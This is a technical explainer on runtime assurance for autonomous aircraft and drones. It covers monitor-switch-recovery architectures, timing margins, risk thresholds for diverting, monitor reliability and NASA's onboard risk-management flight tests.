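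The usual reply is that a miss need not be an accident. Engineers can apply the method to frequent, harmless errors and leave a safety margin for them. If the bound on position error is 3 metres and the aircraft has 5 metres to spare, an error of 3.5 metres is a harmless miss that the computer can learn from. This works if conditions worsen gradually enough to cause small misses before large ones, but not if the camera suddenly locks on to the wrong runway.

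Engineers can also keep the threshold from falling too low in calm conditions by having the computer always use the higher of a fixed threshold and an adaptive one. The computer then misses only when both thresholds would. The fixed threshold keeps its original guarantee while conditions match the calibration data, and the adaptive one can add protection when they change. The drawback is more false alarms in calm air, because the threshold can no longer fall below its fixed value.

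In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès answer part of the long-run objection themselves. They bound how far the working level departs from its ideal value over shorter periods, without knowing the size of the change in advance. To draw a conclusion about misses from this bound, they assume the miss rate varies smoothly with the level. An average over a shorter period is more relevant to a landing, but a miss can still occur at the worst moment.

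An operator with many aircraft could pool their results, so that one aircraft's harmless miss raises the threshold for the others. The long-run average then describes the fleet, and data accumulate faster. But the pool contains no data on a new condition when the first aircraft meets it, and the average may hide one airport where the bound often fails. An adaptive threshold is therefore best used to keep a frequent, recoverable error close to its intended rate. Protection against the rare error that destroys the aircraft must come from physical margins and from a recovery function that does not depend on the same prediction.

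## Deciding what the aircraft should do with a probability

Something must trigger a recovery function early enough and for a good reason. If a landing aircraft's computer calculates a 2% chance of missing the touchdown zone, the aircraft could continue, go around or fly to another airport. The best choice depends on how inaccurate the 2% estimate may be, the drawbacks of each alternative and how much time remains.

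### Monitor, switch and recovery function

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance. In this example, the pilot stands in for the unproven function, and Auto GCAS acts as both the monitor and the recovery.

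For uncrewed aircraft, the standards organisation ASTM International sets out the architecture in F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). It calls the unproven part the complex function, which can be any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or a commercial autopilot. Four trusted components surround it:

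- The input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the other trusted components use them.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- The switch passes on commands from one source at a time.
- The recovery function issues commands that keep the aircraft safe, for example by levelling off, going around or landing.

A safety assessment determines how strictly developers must build and check these four components. The complex function can remain unproven, and developers can update it with few changes to the approval. A person may act as either the complex function or the recovery function.

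ASTM distinguishes a predefined bound, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold at which the monitor acts. For the drone with the 120-metre limit, the bound is 120 metres and the threshold might be 112 metres. The threshold may vary during flight as long as designers decide in advance how, so a risk calculation can, for example, lower it to 105 metres when the wind is rising.

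The architecture protects the aircraft only in conditions where both the monitor and the recovery function work. ASTM calls these conditions the architecture's coverage. If the monitor correctly recognises fog but the recovery function uses the same camera to land, the coverage does not include approaches in fog.

### What NASA's proof establishes

The simplest form of runtime assurance is called simplex, and has one untrusted controller and one trusted one. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA study, describe a general rule for proving that such a system always satisfies a safety property S. They checked the rule with PVS, an interactive theorem prover. The monitor tests a condition M at least every τ seconds and switches to the trusted controller if M is false. Engineers also choose a condition G that describes states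 from which the trusted controller can keep the aircraft safe. They then have to prove three statements:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. Whatever the untrusted controller does before the next check, S stays true, and if M has become false, G is true.
3. From any state in which G is true, the trusted controller keeps S true for as long as it flies.

The proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box and needs only a limit on its effects, such as a maximum speed. A developer can therefore replace one neural network with another without repeating the proof, as long as the limit still holds.

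In one example, a drone follows another and must stay more than D metres behind it. Suppose their speeds differ by at most 10 metres per second, the follower can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks once a second. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before the next check and by another 10² / (2 × 2), or 25 metres, during braking. The monitor must therefore act while the gap is still D + 35 metres. The paper's printed condition gives only D + 24 metres, and this distance would shrink if the monitor checked less often. This is probably a misprint, and the computer-checked files may contain the right formula, but a monitor built from the printed one would act too late.

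In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. An untrusted controller flies it in an inner circle. When the aircraft enters the ring outside that circle, a trusted controller takes over and turns it back to the centre. If the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second and the monitor checks every half second, it could travel 10 metres into the ring before the switch. At a turn rate of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second, its turning circle is 100 metres across, so the ring must be 110 metres wide.

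Slagel and colleagues assume that the trusted controller follows its equations exactly, that the speed limits hold and that the monitor has the true state whenever it checks. Their equations for the turn leave out wind, but a steady wind of 10 metres per second would carry the aircraft almost 80 metres during half a turn, possibly beyond the edge of the airspace. The aircraft therefore needs a wider ring, or a monitor that also checks the wind.

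### Leaving enough time to recover

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states, which satisfy the requirement now, from safe states, in which the controller can continue to satisfy it. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not safe because the driver can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor has to act while the aircraft is still in a safe state, so engineers must account for every delay between the measurement and the end of the recovery. The table gives illustrative figures for the landing aircraft.

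| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Measure the aircraft's state and check the data | 0.2 seconds |
| Wait for the next risk calculation | 1.0 second |
| Calculate the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Switch to the recovery function and move the controls | 0.4 seconds |
| Go around | 5.0 seconds |
| Total | 7.0 seconds |

At 30 metres per second, the aircraft travels 210 metres in the 7 seconds needed for a go-around. A calculation that covers only the next 5 seconds would always warn too late. A 10-second horizon leaves 3 seconds to spare, but predictions become less accurate further ahead, so the monitor will probably give more false alarms.

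The NASA framework contains a similar calculation for two drones that meet head-on between buildings. The trusted controller moves one of them sideways while it continues forwards. With a required separation of D, a sideways acceleration of A and a maximum speed of V for each drone, it must start while they are still at least

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

apart. The square root is the time the drone needs to move D metres sideways, and 2V is the fastest closing speed. If D is 16 metres, A is 2 metres per second squared, V is 15 metres per second and τ is half a second, the distance is 151 metres. A camera that detects other drones only within 100 metres could not support this recovery, even if it never missed one.

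At each check, the computer must therefore determine whether the recovery would still work if started at the next check instead. If it might not, this is the last safe opportunity to use that recovery. A drone with a parachute may have another option, but the parachute needs height to open. In the 2017 edition of its standard, ASTM advised designers to rank multiple recovery functions by considering the aircraft's state, the likely outcomes and how long each recovery takes.

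### When to abandon the plan

Let p be the probability that the aircraft is lost if it continues with its plan, and L the cost of that loss. An alternative, such as diverting to another airport, has a fixed cost C and a probability q of ending in the same loss. The average cost is pL for continuing and C + qL for the alternative, so the aircraft should abandon its plan if

pL > C + qL, which means p > C/L + q

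If a diversion costs 1,000, a loss costs 10 million and the diversion carries no risk, the threshold is 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 10⁻⁴. If the diversion has its own risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴, perhaps because the battery is low, the threshold rises to 4 × 10⁻⁴. The cost of a loss has to include harm to people on the ground. If this raises the cost to 100 million, the threshold for a risk-free diversion falls to 10⁻⁵. An authority may also set a maximum risk that applies whatever a diversion costs.

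Here p is the probability of losing the aircraft, but a runtime calculation usually gives the probability of violating a property, such as staying in the approach corridor. If one departure from the corridor in 50 ends in a loss, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ for losing the aircraft becomes a threshold of 0.5% for leaving the corridor. Engineers can check a probability of that size against a few thousand approaches.

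The rule compares two final choices, but an aircraft can sometimes wait. Suppose the risk of continuing to land is 3 × 10⁻⁴, and a wind report is due in 5 seconds. The report has an 80% chance of showing almost no risk and a 20% chance of showing a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻³. The expected loss is 3,000 if the aircraft lands regardless, 1,000 if it diverts now, and 200 if it waits and diverts only after a bad report. Waiting works only if a safe diversion is still possible after the report arrives.

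An error in the probability matters when it moves the stated risk across the threshold. The table shows tenfold errors with the original threshold of 10⁻⁴.

| True risk | Stated risk | Choice | Average cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Divert | None |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Continue | 4,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Divert | 500 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Continue | None |

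Understating the risk tenfold can cost almost 9,000 on average, when the true risk is just below 10⁻³, while overstating it tenfold costs at most 900. This is a reason for the computer to use an upper bound on the risk instead of a point estimate, the single most plausible value.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the wind is mild, with a risk of 10⁻⁵, and a 10% chance that it is severe, with a risk of 2 × 10⁻³. A computer that uses the most plausible value, 10⁻⁵, would continue. But the average risk is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, so continuing would cost about twice as much as diverting. A computer that uses an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³ would divert, which costs less. If severe wind had only a 1% chance, the average risk would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the same upper bound would cause an unnecessary diversion. The average is the right number for this rule when engineers can trust these probabilities.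 They often can't, and using the upper bound then makes unnecessary diversions more likely, but these cost less than wrongly continuing.

An upper bound may also be wrong. If a computer calculates a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, and the true risk is 1% whenever the bound fails, the overall risk can be as high as 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times the threshold. Engineers therefore have to consider both how often the bound fails and how high the risk could be when it does.

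### What a warning means

To decide what to do after a warning, the aircraft needs the share of warnings that are followed by danger. That share depends on how common danger is and on the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates.

Suppose 1% of manoeuvres would become unsafe, the monitor misses 5% of those, and it gives a false alarm in 10% of safe manoeuvres. Among 10,000 manoeuvres, 100 are unsafe, and the monitor warns in 95 of them. It also warns in 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. The probability of danger after a warning is therefore

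95 / (95 + 990) ≈ 9%

The monitor stays silent in 8,915 cases, five of which are unsafe, so the probability of danger when it is silent is about 0.06%. The next table repeats the calculation for the same monitor in other conditions.

| Share of manoeuvres that are unsafe | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, in calm air | 0.09% | 0.0006% |
| 1%, on average | 9% | 0.06% |
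| 20%, in strong gusts | 70% | 1.4% |

If one unsafe manoeuvre in ten ends in the loss of the aircraft, its computer can compare these figures with the threshold of 10⁻⁴. On average, the risk of loss is 0.9% after a warning, so the aircraft should abandon the manoeuvre, and about 6 × 10⁻⁵ after silence, so it can continue. In strong gusts, the risk after silence is 1.4 × 10⁻³, or 14 times the threshold, so the aircraft should not attempt the manoeuvre. In calm air, the risk after a warning is just below the threshold, so by this rule the aircraft should ignore the warning. Few engineers would design it to do that, because the calculation relies on knowing that only one manoeuvre in 10,000 is unsafe.

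On average, 11 out of 12 warnings from this monitor are false. ASTM asked manufacturers in the 2017 edition of its standard to minimise false alarms because they undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient. It also suggested treating repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly.

### Adding up risk over a flight

A flight of 20 minutes contains 1,200 one-second windows. If the probability of a violation is at most 10⁻⁶ in each, the probability of at least one violation during the flight is at most

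1,200 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.12%

This limit holds whether or not the windows are independent. If they are, the true figure is almost exactly 0.12%. If a single fault, such as a wrongly set altimeter, causes a violation either in every window or in none, the figure could be as low as 10⁻⁶.

A computer that applies the decision rule to one window at a time can miss a large total risk. Suppose every second carries a 2 × 10⁻⁶ risk of losing the aircraft. Each second's risk is far below the threshold of 10⁻⁴, so the aircraft would never divert. But the risk over the whole flight is 0.24%, which is 24 times the threshold. The computer therefore has to compare the risk of the whole remaining plan with the risk and drawbacks of the alternative.

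Engineers can give each flight a risk budget and divide it unevenly. With a budget of 10⁻⁴ for 1,200 seconds, they might allow 10⁻⁸ for each of the first 1,160 seconds. This uses about 12% of the budget and leaves 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ for each of the last 40 seconds, when the aircraft is landing. If the computer calculates the risk for the next 10 seconds and repeats this every second, adding all the results would count most seconds ten times, so the budget should include only windows that do not overlap.

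### How a monitor enters the case for approval

An authority needs a failure rate for the whole system. To first approximation, it is

hazard rate = rate of dangerous faults × Pr(monitor or recovery fails | dangerous fault)

Suppose the complex function produces a dangerous fault once in 1,000 hours. The monitor misses 1% of these faults, and the recovery fails after 0.5% of timely warnings. The probability that either the monitor or the recovery fails is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1.5%, so the hazard rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

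Both percentages must apply to the situations that dangerous faults create. Suppose 10% of the faults occur in low sun, where the monitor misses 60% of them because it uses the same camera, and that it misses 1% of the rest. The monitor then misses 6.9% of all faults, and the hazard rate rises to 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about five times the first estimate.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why two channels can fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if they share no sensor. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, so the product is one joint failure in a million. If all the failures occur in a difficult 1% of demands, each channel fails on 10% of those. Even if the channels fail independently within that 1%, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000, which is a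 hundred times the product.

If a monitor is simple enough that it might contain no faults, engineers can treat it like the simple backup discussed earlier and multiply the probability that it contains any fault by the probability that the complex function fails. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where the main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code and its backup was a much simpler hard-wired system.

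Errors in the estimates of the two probabilities may still be linked. Suppose assessors think there is a 90% chance that the complex function fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and the monitor has a fault with probability 10⁻³, and a 10% chance that both probabilities are ten times higher because the assessors misunderstood the surroundings. Multiplying the two average probabilities gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, but the average of the products is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, about three times as high.

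This argument might apply to a short check of height and climb rate that has been proved correct. It cannot apply to a monitor whose threshold comes from conformal prediction, because its designers expect it to miss a few per cent of unsafe cases. They have to measure how often it misses actual faults.

Even a perfect monitor depends on its inputs. Littlewood and Rushby mention an October 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, involving an Airbus A330 whose software was poor at rejecting false spikes in angle-of-attack data and had no independent backup. If a complex function and its monitor both received the same false angle, their separate designs would not help.

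To include such conditions, engineers can work out how each affects the others instead of assuming independence. Herencia-Zapana, Hagen and Narkawicz, in *Formalizing Probabilistic Safety Claims*, do this for an aircraft that predicts conflicts from other aircraft's radio messages. The conditions are errors in satellite navigation and the number of messages lost in a row. In one of their settings, each aircraft's position is accurate to 30 metres and its velocity to 0.3 metres per second, each with 95% confidence. After 10 seconds without a message, a prediction 3 minutes ahead could be wrong by

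2 × 30 + 2 × 0.3 × 190 = 174 metres

The aircraft can add this distance to the required separation. But the margin depends on two positions and two velocities, and if each has a 5% chance of an error beyond its limit, the probability that all four errors are within their limits could be as low as 80%. A safety claim has to account for the cases where at least one error exceeds its limit. Engineers can use this method to add a newly discovered condition without rebuilding the whole argument.

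Runtime assurance can also create danger when nothing is wrong. If false alarms trigger a recovery once in 10 hours, and one recovery in 100,000 ends in an accident, they add 10⁻⁶ per hour to the hazard rate. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary NASA recommendations, therefore ask developers to identify the hazards that a monitor introduces and include them in the safety analysis. They also recommend that:

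- developers assure the monitor to a level that matches the worst outcome it is meant to prevent
- conditions that disable the complex function do not disable the monitor
- developers verify that the recovery function is safe from any viable state in which the monitor may start it.

If the worst outcome is catastrophic, the first of these points implies the strictest assurance level for the monitor. That level is hard to reach if the monitor is itself a neural network or uses a long simulation to calculate the risk. A designer could use the network for early warnings and add a simple, proved check as the final safeguard.

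Sources differ on how much assurance the complex function still needs. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to assurance during design. Brat and Pai state that the complex function must still be assured even when runtime assurance is used. The hazard-rate formula supports their caution, because if the complex function produces ten times as many dangerous faults, the hazard rate is ten times as high, even with the same monitor and recovery.

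### NASA's flight tests

NASA has flown a system that assesses risk on board and commands a response. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) describes its design for a drone with eight rotors. The system and the drone's commercial autopilot run on separate computers. About once a second, the system reads information such as battery condition, motor speeds, vibration, wind and the number of navigation satellites. A Bayesian network, which links causes to effects through tables of probabilities, then estimates the chance of each of several failures, including a loss of control.

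The system also predicts where the drone would fall after a loss of control. It estimates the probability of at least one casualty from the number of people there, the shelter that buildings give them and the force of the impact. The two probabilities determine the response.

| Probability of losing control | Casualty probability below 25% | 25% to 75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land immediately | Land immediately | Land immediately |
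| 10% to 50% | Continue | Land at an assigned place | Land immediately |
| 1% to 10% | Continue | Land at an assigned place | Land at an assigned place |
| Below 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue or ask the operator |

This table does not follow the expected-loss rule. With a 49% chance of losing control and a 24% chance of a casualty if that happens, the combined risk is about 12%, and the drone continues. With 1% and 25%, the combined risk is 0.25%, but the drone breaks off its flight. The project's experts also used judgement to set the probabilities of losing control. During the tests, a simulated strong wind was enough to put the probability at 10%. The team avoided damaging the motors or autopilot in flight, so the tests could not show whether a drone with a stated probability of 10% loses control one time in ten.

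Other dangers trigger a response directly. The drone hovers if it comes within 50 feet (15 metres) of an obstacle, for example, and lands immediately if its navigation fails. If several responses are due at once, landing immediately takes priority, followed by landing at an assigned place, then hovering. Before sending a command, the system checks that the autopilot can carry it out in its current state.

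The developers first replayed modified flight records through the software. They tested 92 configurations of the Bayesian network, found and corrected a design error, and then repeated all 92 tests successfully. Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe the subsequent flights in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded its decisions. In another 54, up to October 2023, it sent its commands to the autopilot. The flights took place over an empty test range in Virginia, with simulated buildings and crowds.

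In one flight where the system's commands were active, it made the drone hover twice when it came too close to virtual buildings. It then ordered a landing at an assigned place as the drone approached a dense crowd. Further on, the drone was between two buildings and above even more people, so the system had to choose between hovering and landing immediately, and it started to land, following the priority list. After each response, the pilot took over, flew past the danger and switched the system on again.

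The priorities worked as designed, but the last response in this flight is questionable. The system ordered an immediate landing because many people were below, but landing there would bring the drone down among them. A controlled descent is less dangerous than a fall, but flying on to an empty area might be safer than either. To choose, the system would need to calculate the risk of each response as well as the risk of continuing.

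In another flight, the system responded to buildings, crowds and finally a low battery. It called for an immediate landing when the battery ran low, but the pilot took control and flew the drone back towards its launch point before landing. The autopilot also reacted independently to a weak radio signal and began to fly to a landing place. Two independent functions on the same aircraft can therefore issue commands for different reasons, and NASA has started work to coordinate them.

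Ancel and colleagues found that the onboard computers updated their results at least once a second, with no significant delays, and that the autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases. They conclude that the virtual surroundings allowed good verification but not full validation. The software did what its designers specified, but the tests could not show whether its responses would reduce harm in a real city.

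The recovery was also only partly independent, because hovering and landing were modes of the same commercial autopilot that the system supervised. A fault that left the autopilot unable to control the drone could have disabled every response. Ancel and colleagues state that a full version would need a separate, highly assured controller.
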